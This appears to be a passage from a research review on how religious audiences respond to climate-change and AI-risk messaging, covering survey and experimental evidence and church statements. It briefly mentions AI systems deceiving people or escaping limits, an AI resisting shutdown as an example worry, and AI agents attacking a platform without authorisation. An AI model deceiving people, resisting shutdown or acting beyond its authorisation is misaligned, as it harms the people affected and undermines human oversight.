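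Weekly Mass-goers also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue. Catholics as a whole did not change their views on whether the world was warming significantly more than anyone else. Among people who had denied warming in March, weekly Mass-goers shifted the most, but only 181 people in the survey had denied it, and perhaps a dozen or two of those were weekly Mass-goers. Chance alone would produce a result as strong as each of the two for weekly Mass-goers, on religion and on denial, seven or eight times in a hundred.

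Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also asked why support for action grew. People who became surer that the world was warming tended to want more action, and this link was stronger than the one between wanting action and seeing warming as a religious issue. They concluded that the pope gained support for climate policy by persuading Catholics of the facts rather than of a religious duty. But the causation could run the other way, since someone who comes to favour a policy has a reason to sound more certain of the facts behind it.

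Their result may not be due to the encyclical alone. Francis toured the United States in late September 2015, shortly before the second round of interviews, and the large crowds and warm coverage may have changed more minds than a long document. They also assumed that nothing else had affected weekly Mass-goers more than other people over those seven months. In Europe, where they compared survey answers from the 15 days before and after the encyclical's release, Catholics became slightly more likely than others to describe themselves as people who care for nature. The shift was about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale and only borderline significant.

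### An experiment with Catholic voters

In late 2015, David Buckley, a political scientist at the University of Louisville, randomly assigned some members of a representative sample of Catholic voters to read an environmental message from Pope Francis and others to read a similar message from unnamed environmental leaders. Religion News Service reported that 37% of Catholic Republicans who read about the encyclical said humans were responsible for climate change, compared with 27% of those who read the secular message.

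Those Republicans moved towards the pope's view, whereas the conservatives Li interviewed seemed to move away from it or stay put. Buckley's participants read about the encyclical in a survey, while many conservatives outside the survey learned of it from its critics. Rush Limbaugh and others implied that summer that the pope was a Marxist. The difference in how people learned of the encyclical would explain both results, but Buckley did not test this. His participants also answered just after reading, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

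Buckley (2020), in *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division*, reports that the pope's message affected conservatives and highly religious Catholics, but no differently from other Catholics, so it did not bring the two groups closer together. Existing opinions of Francis mattered much more, and people who approved of his leadership responded very differently from those who did not. Catholics' respect for the office of pope apparently did not carry over to a pope they disliked.

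### Who moved, and how far party loyalty held them back

Landrum and Vasquez (2020) reviewed the research on the encyclical in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* and found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently. Across the whole population, they found small, "potentially temporary" increases in concern about climate change, in the pope's credibility and in the view that climate change is a moral issue. The evidence that the encyclical caused these increases is correlational.

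The most observant Catholics changed their views most after both the 1983 letter and the encyclical. They may have done so because they were more likely to hear what the pope and the bishops wanted, and to hear it from people who approved. Buckley's experiment gives a reason to doubt that they defer more to their leaders, because highly religious Catholics responded no more than others when everyone read the same message.

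Party loyalty limited the encyclical's effect more than that of the bishops' letter, because most Catholics already supported a nuclear freeze in 1983, while most Catholic Republicans in 2015 rejected the pope's view of the climate. In Buckley's experiment, reading the pope's message raised the share of Catholic Republicans who blamed humans for climate change to 37%, still 25 points below the share of Catholic Democrats who did so before the encyclical. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different surveys. Political scientists had noted in Good Authority's *Will Catholic Republicans side with the pope on climate change?* that politics was the best predictor of Catholics' environmental views.

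They also noted that Catholics who went to church often were less likely to support the death penalty. The American bishops have opposed it for decades, and repeated teaching may change more minds than a single letter, but people who already dislike executions may also find it easier to stay in a church that shares their view. Few parishes gave *Laudato Si'* that kind of attention. In a survey taken a month after its release, 40% of American Catholics had heard of it, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass. That is about 9% of all American Catholics, close to the share of Richmond's parishioners who had learned of the bishops' letter from the pulpit three decades earlier.

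## Which framings have worked, and which have put believers off?

We can't tell from reactions to Pope Francis's encyclical whether the speaker or the argument moved people. Doug Hayhoe and his colleagues cut the Christian content from the climate lecture but kept the same speaker, and the change made almost no difference to the lecture's effect.

Brown (2020), in *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, an undergraduate thesis, varied both the messenger and the theme. Climate sceptics read a message about immigration, national security or climate science from either an academic or a practitioner who knew the subject through their job. Practitioners persuaded the sceptics significantly more than academics did, while the theme made no significant difference. One student project is weak evidence, but researchers have rarely varied messenger and theme together.

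### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of values that the audience holds, even if the speaker has different reasons for it. For example, *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) suggests defending same-sex marriage to conservatives by appealing to family values and national cohesion. The technique draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity.

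In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer suspected that environmental campaigners mostly appealed to liberal values. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces and found more language about harm and care than about any other concern. Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. The first described the destruction of nature and the need to care for it, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. The second described contamination and the need to purify the environment, with pictures of smog, dirty drinking water and a forest full of garbage. The third was a history of neckties.

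Conservatives who read the purity text had greener attitudes and were surer that humans were causing global warming than conservatives who read either of the other texts. The gap between conservatives and liberals nearly disappeared on environmental attitudes and support for environmental laws, but only narrowed on global warming.

The participants leaned liberal, however, averaging about 3 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The results for "conservatives" are statistical estimates for someone at about 4.4, just right of the middle. The purity text also described a different problem, dirty drinking water, which is closer to most readers' lives than a coral reef. Feinberg and Willer suggested that conservatives may have taken the writer for a fellow conservative, in which case the wording worked by changing who seemed to be speaking.

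Christopher Wolsko and his colleagues appealed to patriotism, respect for authority and purity, and added pictures of flags and bald eagles, according to OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016). Conservatives became more favourable to environmental causes, while liberals did not noticeably change. Readers also infer from flags and eagles what sort of person is probably speaking, so this study cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the apparent speaker either.

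Later tests were less encouraging. For *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), Kim, Hammond and Milfont published their method and predictions before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. They gave 705 American adults either a message about loyalty, authority or purity, or a plain environmental message. None of the three moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in how willing they were to save energy and recycle, or in whether they wanted more information. Kim and colleagues add that an unpublished study by another researcher failed to reproduce the main results of one of Wolsko's experiments, while a Turkish study did reproduce the purity effect.

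Kim and colleagues asked about household habits rather than laws or global warming, so their study was not an exact repeat of Feinberg and Willer's experiment. Only about 30% of their participants were conservatives, or roughly 54 in each group. But *Green and Good?* (2024) also found little benefit. It tested five moral framings of climate messages on 715 adults, and matching the framing to a person's values did not increase support for climate policy. Readers did perceive mismatched messages as less effective.

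The wrong framing can also put people off in practice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* cites an experiment in which an environmental label on energy-efficient light bulbs made conservatives less likely to buy them, even though the bulbs and the savings were the same. This evidence suggests that appealing to values an audience doesn't share drives people away more easily than appealing to shared values persuades them.

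### Messages about God's creation

Religious framings have done somewhat better, at least with Christians who heard no opposing message. In *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found in national surveys that Christians named protecting God's creation as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. They then tested a message about the Christian duty to look after the earth in two experiments with 1,620 people in all. Beliefs about the environment and climate change rose significantly in both experiments, the second of which was preregistered.

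Part of the gain came from people who started to see environmental protection as a moral and religious issue, and part came from people who started to think that other Christians cared about it. So the message worked partly because people learned from it what others in their group thought, much as churchgoers revised their idea of what their church stands for when they learned what its clergy think.

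Faith Shin and Jesse Preston had 588 people each read an article that used Bible passages to argue for care of the earth, one that used them to argue for human dominion over it, or an unrelated one. In a second experiment, 498 people read about the pope's encyclical, his views on birth control, or something else. The articles on care for nature raised moral concern about climate change in both experiments. The dominion article did not lower it in the same way.

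A different religious message may lower concern. John Kane and Samuel Perry randomly assigned more than 3,300 American adults to read that religious scholars agree God controls the earth's future, to read that scholars agree humans do, or to read nothing. In *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, they report that people who read about God's control were less likely than those who read about human control to call climate change a major problem, to want new policies, or to ask for information from the government's climate agency.

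Participants were randomly assigned an article, so this is stronger evidence than the surveys on the same belief. But Kane and Perry found that the article about human control had the larger effect, so much of the difference came from greater concern among its readers. This is not clear from the paper's title.

Participants in these experiments did not hear opposing arguments, but some did in a study by McCright and colleagues (2016). It tested four promising framings for action on climate change, including Christian stewardship, and also showed some participants a message denying climate change. The framings had little or no effect on what people believed. The denial message lowered belief in climate change, most of all among conservatives. Evangelicals who listened to Christian radio after 2008 were in much the same position as the participants who read both messages.

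Campaigners have also used polls to look for compelling messages. In 2013 the progressive Christian magazine Sojourners commissioned a poll of nearly 1,100 people, oversampling evangelicals. According to Sojourners' *Talking to Evangelicals About Climate Change*, 60% of evangelicals agreed that climate change was happening. A quarter were undecided or only "somewhat sure" that it was not, and Sojourners counted them as people who might be persuaded. The poll also found evangelical Republicans more willing to support action than other Republicans, which contradicts most of the research on religion and party. Sojourners wanted to help the creation care movement, as did the Evangelical Climate Initiative when it published its own poll in 2006. Such polls record which arguments people like, but people can like an argument without changing their minds.

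### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy attached to it. In their experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then about a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for instance on new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

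In an experiment about crime, liberals who favoured gun control were similarly more likely to play down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

None of these experiments had more than 188 participants, so each percentage for Republicans comes from a few dozen people, and the true difference could be much smaller than 33 points. The idea does fit the change of mind that Barrett Duke of the Southern Baptists described.

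Solution aversion matters most for dangers that no country can manage alone. Evangelicals have been less willing than other Americans to support international climate policy. The Conversation's *Faith and politics mix to drive evangelical Christians' climate change denial* (2020) quotes a warning from an evangelical coalition, which included Focus on the Family and the Family Research Council, that environmentalism was trying to put America and the world "under its destructive control".

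Some proposals for controlling superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, would require a treaty and foreign inspectors in American data centres. If Campbell and Kay are right, conservative believers who first hear of the danger together with such a treaty will be more inclined to doubt the danger. They should find it more credible when it is presented with a remedy they already like. One such remedy might be making companies pay for the damage their systems cause, which Americans support according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. No one seems to have tested whether the choice of remedy has this effect for AI.

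However, if the danger does require a treaty, a campaign that promotes a more popular remedy and avoids mentioning a treaty may gain supporters who will leave when a treaty comes up.

### Five framings of AI

Religious speakers talk about AI in at least five ways, and each one makes some dangers easier to see than others.

| Framing | What it draws attention to | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are made in the image of God | Machines that replace, imitate or degrade people | Dangers that have nothing to do with human likeness, such as AI help with a biological weapon |
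| Idolatry and the Tower of Babel | The builders' pride and the users' devotion | Accidents caused by modest people with good intentions |
| Protection of children and work | Harms that families can already see | Loss of control over more powerful systems |
| The Antichrist | Deception, and great power in few hands | The technical reasons why AI systems fail, and what engineers or lawmakers could do about them |
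| National leadership against China | Who will control the most powerful systems | Dangers that would threaten every country, whoever built the system |

Speakers often combine framings. For example, *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025), a commentary on a Seventh-day Adventist website, uses the image of God, idolatry, children, work and prophecy.

The first framing comes from Genesis and holds that people's worth does not depend on what they can do, so a machine that outperforms them does not reduce it. Believers can therefore object to replacing a teacher with a chatbot even if the chatbot teaches well. But the doctrine can also lead speakers to focus on what machines are rather than what they can do. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports on a paper that Samuel gave in October 2026. A listener might infer from the paper's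 main claim that AI is less dangerous than people think, but a system does not need to be conscious to break into a bank's computers. Samuel himself warned that technology could come to rule the people it was meant to serve.

An idol is something that people make and then worship. Jones can point to people in the technology industry who talk in almost those terms, such as Anthony Levandowski, who founded a "church of AI". In the story of Babel, people build a tower to reach the heavens and God scatters them. Both framings express a suspicion of technology companies that many secular people share. But idolatry is usually a sin that a person repents of, so a congregation may decide to spend less time on its phones and never consider a law. And because God himself stops the builders of Babel, some listeners may expect him to intervene again. Kane and Perry's experiment suggests that this expectation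 would make them less concerned.

Framings about children and jobs have the most evidence behind them, though none of it comes from a specifically religious audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and the risk of human extinction did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who reacted to messages about AI. Engagious concluded that messages worked for all of them when they began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their limits or deceived people, and only then described future catastrophes.

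That order might solve the framing's main weakness. Parliament or Congress could ban chatbots that flirt with children and still leave companies free to build superintelligence, so a campaign about children also needs to persuade its supporters to care about the larger danger. Focus groups are a reasonable way to find a promising sequence, but they are too small to show how many people would go on to worry about superintelligence.

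Speakers who stress national leadership usually argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump in May 2025 with what Jones calls an "America First mindset". They wanted the country to develop useful AI tools quickly, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This framing avoids solution aversion because it asks conservatives to accept a limit without giving up the race. But critics can always cite a rival's progress as an argument against the limit. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a secular group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, shared the letter with journalists. Opponents of the 2006 climate campaign emphasized its outside backers, and the same could happen here.

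No published experiment appears to have tested any of the five framings of AI on a religious audience. The closest research is *God or the Machine* (2026), which surveyed 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious Americans. The more religious people were, the more negative their attitudes to AI, and the American survey examined whether belief in the image of God or an aversion to "playing God" could explain why. The results point to social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature as explanations. The researchers did not show participants any messages, so the results do not establish whether a sermon on either theme would change a listener's mind.

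### The Antichrist pitch

Many Christians expect a deceiver, the Antichrist, to appear before Jesus returns. An agnostic who grew up Christian tried to use this belief in *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. He presented a chatbot that claimed to be Jesus, hoping that the Vatican would warn priests about it and that Christians would then support regulating AI.

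A Christian who had grown up evangelical and become Catholic replied that if this had been his introduction to AI risk, it would have made him "less likely to take concerns about AI seriously". He argued that anyone can claim to be Jesus, so a chatbot that does so proves nothing. The argument also sounded to him like a conspiracy theory, and he thought more evangelicals had learned to distrust such claims than were drawn to them. He also thought it dishonest to steer people through religious beliefs that one does not share. A second Christian doubted that the story fitted, since believers who study the end times expect a war with a personal Satan, and a dangerous AI is more like a meteor.

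These are the opinions of a few people on a website that most churchgoers don't know. But they point out that an audience may notice the reframing, a problem that experiments on moral reframing mostly ignore. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message that would win conservatives over to environmental causes. Nearly three-quarters chose the one written in conservative terms because they expected it to work, but participants overall felt more honest about the liberal one. Readers in an experiment never learn that the writer felt this way, but a congregation might.

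A pastor who expects the Antichrist could use the framing honestly, but it might not persuade the congregation to support regulation. Many evangelicals expect the Antichrist to rule through a single world government. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, suggested in a 2025 interview with the New York Times that the Antichrist could take power by talking constantly about existential risks and the need to regulate them. To people who find that plausible, an international agency that controls AI would look like the government they believe scripture warns of.

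## What do religious people think about AI today?

Sermons and campaigns about AI reach people who already have an opinion of it, and in the United States that opinion is mostly wary. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The figures were almost the same a year earlier. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that in another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good.

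National polls on AI often sort answers by party and age but not by religion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, sorts 1,320 adults' answers by party, age and how much they use AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*, which found 72% of voters concerned about AI, does have columns for evangelicals, Catholics, Jews, Muslims and atheists, but a typical national sample of a thousand voters would include only about ten Muslims. Most of the detailed evidence on religious Americans comes from academics and from firms that study churches.

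### Hopeful members and worried pastors

The most widely reported surveys are the Barna Group's, run with Gloo, a company that sells software, including AI tools, to churches. Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. It usually counts people as practicing Christians if they identify as Christian, say their faith is very important to them and have been to church in the past month. The table gives results from Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*.

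| Share who agree | All US adults | Practicing Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is making the world a better place | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 53% | 66% | 59% |
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |

Practicing Christians were more hopeful about AI than the public and equally likely to call it a threat. Only a minority held both views at once, although Barna concludes that the same people hold both. When Barna combined the answers into one score for opportunity and one for risk, 19% of practicing Christians scored high on both, compared with 10% of other Christians and 7% of people with no faith. The gap between age groups was larger, with 20% of Millennials and 2% of Baby Boomers scoring high on both.

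Barna's surveys probably overstate how hopeful people are about AI. Barna found that 53% of adults said AI makes the world better, while only 16% told Pew three months later that it would be good for society. Part of the difference must come from the questions, because Barna asked people to agree or disagree with a statement about the present and Pew asked about the future. Pew also recruits its panel at random and questions some members by phone, whereas Barna filled quotas for traits such as age, race and income from people who take surveys online, who may be more at ease with AI than other adults. Comparisons between groups within Barna's survey are more reliable, since this problem affects all the groups.

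Gloo gains if churches believe that their members welcome AI, and companies with similar interests are behind other surveys in this field. Barna has also worked with Pushpay, which sells church software. ACS Technologies, another seller of church software, published *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026). ACS surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026, about a fifth of them Catholic. It reported that Catholics were open to parishes using AI for translation, newsletters and office work, but less open to it where it would replace human contact. Its press release doesn't give the percentages. Barna did publish results that are awkward for Gloo, especially the pastors' distrust, which suggests that Gloo's money did not determine what Barna reported.

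Protestant pastors were 15 percentage points more likely than practicing Christians to see a threat in AI, and 79% of them called it biased, compared with 54% of practicing Christians. The comparison is loose because the practicing Christians presumably include Catholics. Even so, pastors may be easier to recruit than their congregations for a campaign that warns about AI. On climate change, by contrast, evangelical ministers are more likely than their members to doubt the danger.

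### What are they worried about?

People who agree that "AI is a threat" may have different threats in mind. One churchgoer may agree because a chatbot gave her son bad advice, another because his employer is replacing its call centre, and a third because she thinks machines will escape human control. Barna would record the same answer for all three.

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), based on the same surveys, found that 83% of practicing Christians and 94% of pastors were worried about AI misinterpreting scripture. Among practicing Christians, 73% were worried about people losing their faith because of AI, 72% about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65% about AI acting as a replacement for God.

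Despite these worries, nearly half of practicing Christians (48%) said they would trust AI to help them grow spiritually, compared with 12% of pastors. About a third (34%) agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Mbah reported in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* (November 2026) that most pastors do not want AI to avoid difficult theological questions. They seem to want it to answer them well.

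Some experimental evidence supports the fear that AI weakens faith. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. The experiment measured a temporary change after a short text, so it is only slight evidence that years of using chatbots would lead people to stop attending church.

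Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,200 people who attend Protestant services at least monthly, conducted from 2 to 7 September 2025. 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," half of them strongly, and 28% disagreed. Concern was higher among churchgoers who passed a four-statement test of evangelical belief (67%) than among the rest (55%).

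The other two statements in the survey were also about church life. Churchgoers divided almost evenly on whether there was anything wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare a sermon. They were also split on whether they would value a sermon that applied biblical principles to AI, with 42% saying they would and 43% saying they would not. Interest in such a sermon was highest among churchgoers under 50, about half of whom would value one, and lowest among those aged 65 and over (33%). Black churchgoers (51%) were more interested than white ones (39%).

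Lifeway also surveyed pastors and found that 10% used AI regularly, 32% were experimenting with it, and 38% were avoiding or ignoring it, according to Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026). When given six possible problems with using AI in their ministry, most pastors chose errors (84%), unreliable sources (81%) and bias (76%). Smaller majorities chose undisclosed use, plagiarism, and the objection that God has always shared his word through people. All six concern the honesty and accuracy of religious content, so the question did not cover other risks, such as AI's role in biological weapons.

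Small changes in wording matter even within this one kind of worry. Barna found that 63% of pastors worried about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes a separate 2025 survey of church leaders. Few of them feared that AI would replace them outright, but 65% worried that it could displace their spiritual guidance. Only 5% said their church had a policy on AI.

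### Five kinds of worry

Academic surveys have asked religious people about a wider range of dangers. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, including a robot doctor recommending cancer treatment, faked recordings in an election, phone scams, and heavier policing of certain communities. The table lists five kinds of worry about AI and, for each, the closest question that these surveys asked religious people.

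| Kind of worry | Example | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to faith and clergy | A chatbot misquotes the Bible and a believer trusts it | Barna and Lifeway Research asked several |
| Harm to children | A teenager gives up her friends for a chatbot | Palm and colleagues asked about kindergarten children who befriend robot teachers |
| Lost jobs | A firm replaces its accountants with AI | Palm and colleagues asked about AI threatening a job that someone enjoys |
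| Loss of control | An AI system resists attempts to switch it off | None, though Palm and colleagues asked about robots becoming conscious |
| Human extinction | An AI system, or people using one, kills everyone | None |

There is far more data on religious people's worries about faith and clergy than on their other worries about AI. Palm and colleagues asked about children and jobs, but they combined all eight answers into one score before they looked at religion, so their analysis doesn't show whether religious people worry more about robot teachers or about scams. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but that figure covers the public as a whole.

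The churchgoers in Lifeway's 61% were thinking about Christianity, and many may have had only computer-written sermons in mind, so the figure isn't evidence that they support limits on superintelligence. Lifeway didn't ask whether they feared a catastrophe. Billet's study of beliefs about the end of the world came closer to that question, but AI was only one example of the technological risks it covered.

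### Are more religious people more worried?

Palm and colleagues found that religious people were slightly more worried about AI. Respondents rated how religious they were from 1 to 7, and each additional point was associated with 0.08 points more worry on a seven-point scale. The most religious were therefore about half a point more worried than the least religious, after controlling for party, education, income, trust in science and experience with AI. Party made no difference, in sharp contrast to climate change. The survey is two and a half years old, though, and party differences may have emerged since.

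Religious people worried a little more about AI, but they were no less supportive of developing it. The difference in support between the most and least religious was close to zero.

Other studies, including *God or the Machine* in Chile and the United States, have found a link between religion and unease about AI. In *The Relationship between Religiosity Level and Emotional Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Kozak and Fel found that religious Polish students reported intense fear and anger about AI more often than indifferent or irreligious students did.

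The same two researchers complicated that result a year later. In *Religion and Emotions Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Fel and Kozak (2025) surveyed 1,088 students in Poland and 1,010 in the United Kingdom in late 2023 and early 2024. This time they grouped students by religion, and found that Christians, followers of other religions and students with no religion did not differ in how much they feared AI. The two results could both hold if fear of AI varies with strength of belief but not with religious membership. Two-thirds of the Polish students called themselves Roman Catholic, and many of them may rarely pray or go to Mass.

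Yet religious people also seem to use AI more for personal advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September, with each sample balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and party. People who prayed and attended services more often said they asked chatbots for moral advice more often, and the link held after the researchers allowed for age, education, income and politics. The link was moderate, with religious practice accounting for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

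Zheng and colleagues think religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly out of habit. Religious people reported seeking moral advice more from many sources, such as friends and family, and a chatbot was one more source. This link was stronger among people with easy access to other advice, so a lack of anyone else to ask does not explain it. Religious people were also more willing to see chatbots as moral authorities, which explained a smaller part of the link.

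People can worry about AI and still use it, just as some people worry about social media and check it hourly. But survey response habits may also explain part of these findings. Some people choose high numbers on any scale and agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. If religious respondents do this a little more often, they will report more hope, more worry, and more advice from every source, without differing much in their real views. In Fel and Kozak's study, followers of non-Christian religions reported more trust in AI than Christians did, but also more anger, sadness and disgust. Response habits cannot explain everything, since Barna's practicing Christians were no more likely than other adults to call AI a threat. Researchers could check by observing behavior, for example by counting the questions people ask a chatbot.

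*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public about AI systems that could have experiences, such as feeling pain. More religious people were more in favour of regulating such systems now and of banning them, while people further to the right politically were less in favour of regulating them now. White evangelicals tend to be both religious and conservative, so their faith would predict more support for regulation now and their politics less. The survey did not cover banning AI for being dangerous, and someone who thinks that only God should create minds might want to ban even a harmless AI. Among AI researchers, the more religious were more in favour of governments encouraging such systems.

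### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) report eight experiments with 2,462 people. When participants were thinking about God, they relied less on recommendations from humans and were more willing to consider those from AI. The choices ranged from films and food to investment funds and dental procedures.

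They argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and makes advice from another human less appealing. They also tested whether people favour AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. In data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, they found a matching pattern in the use of robo-advisers, programs that manage people's investments. This last result is a correlation, and it could reflect other differences between people and countries that differ in religion.

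The experiments have not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five that had run online, following the original procedures closely. The overall effect was not statistically different from zero. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect link, the first four results were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. FORRT's entry in a register of repeated studies, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists the attempt as failed.

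Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why their results differed from the original ones. The original researchers, Karataş and Cutright, suggested in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that the difference might depend on whether participants had followed the instruction to think about God and on what they already thought of AI. That may be right, but almost any failed repetition can be explained afterwards by a condition that nobody had specified. Stating the conditions in advance and running the experiments again would settle it.

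Nine published studies found that reminders of God lead people to take more risks, but the effect did not appear when other researchers repeated two of them with 1,104 people for *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* So we shouldn't assume that a sermon will make a congregation more trusting of AI simply by mentioning God.

### Other religions and countries

In Fel and Kozak's study, students from non-Christian religions reported stronger feelings about AI than Christian students did. On a five-point scale, they scored about 0.4 points higher for anger, sadness and disgust, and about 0.2 points higher for trust. Parts of the paper's text reverse the trust and disgust results, but its comparison table is clear. The researchers expected followers of Eastern religions to be more open to technology, but 167 of the 277 students in the non-Christian group were Muslims and another 38 were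 Jehovah's Witnesses, who consider themselves Christian. Nearly all the Muslims were studying in the United Kingdom, while most of the Christians were in Poland, so some of the gap may be due to country rather than religion.

Older studies suggest that Buddhists are more relaxed about AI. Fel and Kozak cite research from 2022 in which young Muslims and Christians were more troubled than young Buddhists by AI that collects data on people's emotions without their knowledge. They also cite a comparison of 4,049 people in Japan and the United States, in which the Americans had less positive attitudes to robots. But Japan and the United States differ in so many ways that religion may have little to do with that result.

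*My Boss the Computer* (2021) asked students about having AI systems as managers. Buddhists were the least likely to be worried, and Muslims were the most likely to have a negative attitude. More religious Muslims and Buddhists seemed more anxious than less religious ones, while Christians with strong faith seemed, if anything, slightly less anxious. The estimates were very uncertain, and several are compatible with no difference. The students also answered before chatbots were in wide use.

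### Christians who have thought about extinction

There are no polls of religious people on loss of control or human extinction, so the best evidence is what a few well-informed believers say. For its September 2026 article *AI takeover*, the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and thinkers about the danger. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above one in ten. In July, a group of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform, without authorisation.

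Most of the people the newspaper quoted were more concerned about serious harm from AI than about extinction. John Wyatt, a research scientist, called human extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. Gavin Merrifield, who heads the organisation Christians in Science, accepted that AI "potentially endangers much", but was cynical about companies that call for caution just as their share prices look shaky. His suspicion is reasonable, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger because, as he said, people outside the companies had been urging caution for years.

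David Watts, a biophysicist, went furthest, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. He also argued that machines could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, and that rival groups of superintelligent robots would probably destroy one another. This is the weakest of the arguments, because an AI system could help make a deadly virus or disable a power grid without a body, and a war between machines would endanger people too.

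The newspaper chose whom to ask, and none of these men speaks for British evangelicals. But their answers show that a single question about "AI risk" would miss much of what they think. Wyatt would tell a pollster that he was worried about AI but did not expect it to wipe out humanity.

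## How did churches come to speak about AI risk?

The Christians whom Evangelicals Now interviewed in September 2026 spoke only for themselves, but churches and groups of religious leaders had been publishing joint statements on AI since 2019. Most of these were about everyday ethics, such as privacy, honesty and the proper use of chatbots. The table lists the main statements and shows whether the people behind them also addressed catastrophe, meaning AI systems that escape human control or help to kill huge numbers of people.

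| Date | Who spoke | Main concerns | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | The Southern Baptists' ethics agency and about 65 evangelical leaders | Human dignity, moral responsibility, privacy | No, and they said they did not fear the future |
| June 2023 | The Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting | Human dignity, careful development and use | No |
| January 2025 | Two Vatican departments | Human intelligence, work, war | Yes, briefly |
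| May 2025 | Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and other Christian leaders, in a letter to President Trump | American leadership, jobs | Yes, machines that nobody can control |
| October 2025 | Scientists and public figures, with some religious leaders | Superintelligence | Yes, and they asked for a ban |
| May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | Concentrated power, work, war | Autonomous weapons and an arms race, but not superintelligence |
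| June 2026 | The heads of most Southern Baptist national bodies | AI in ministry | No |

### The evangelical statement of 2019

In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the Southern Baptists' ethics agency, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) listed among the first signatories J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention, and Wayne Grudem, the Bible professor who had doubted that God would let good and necessary human activities destroy the earth.
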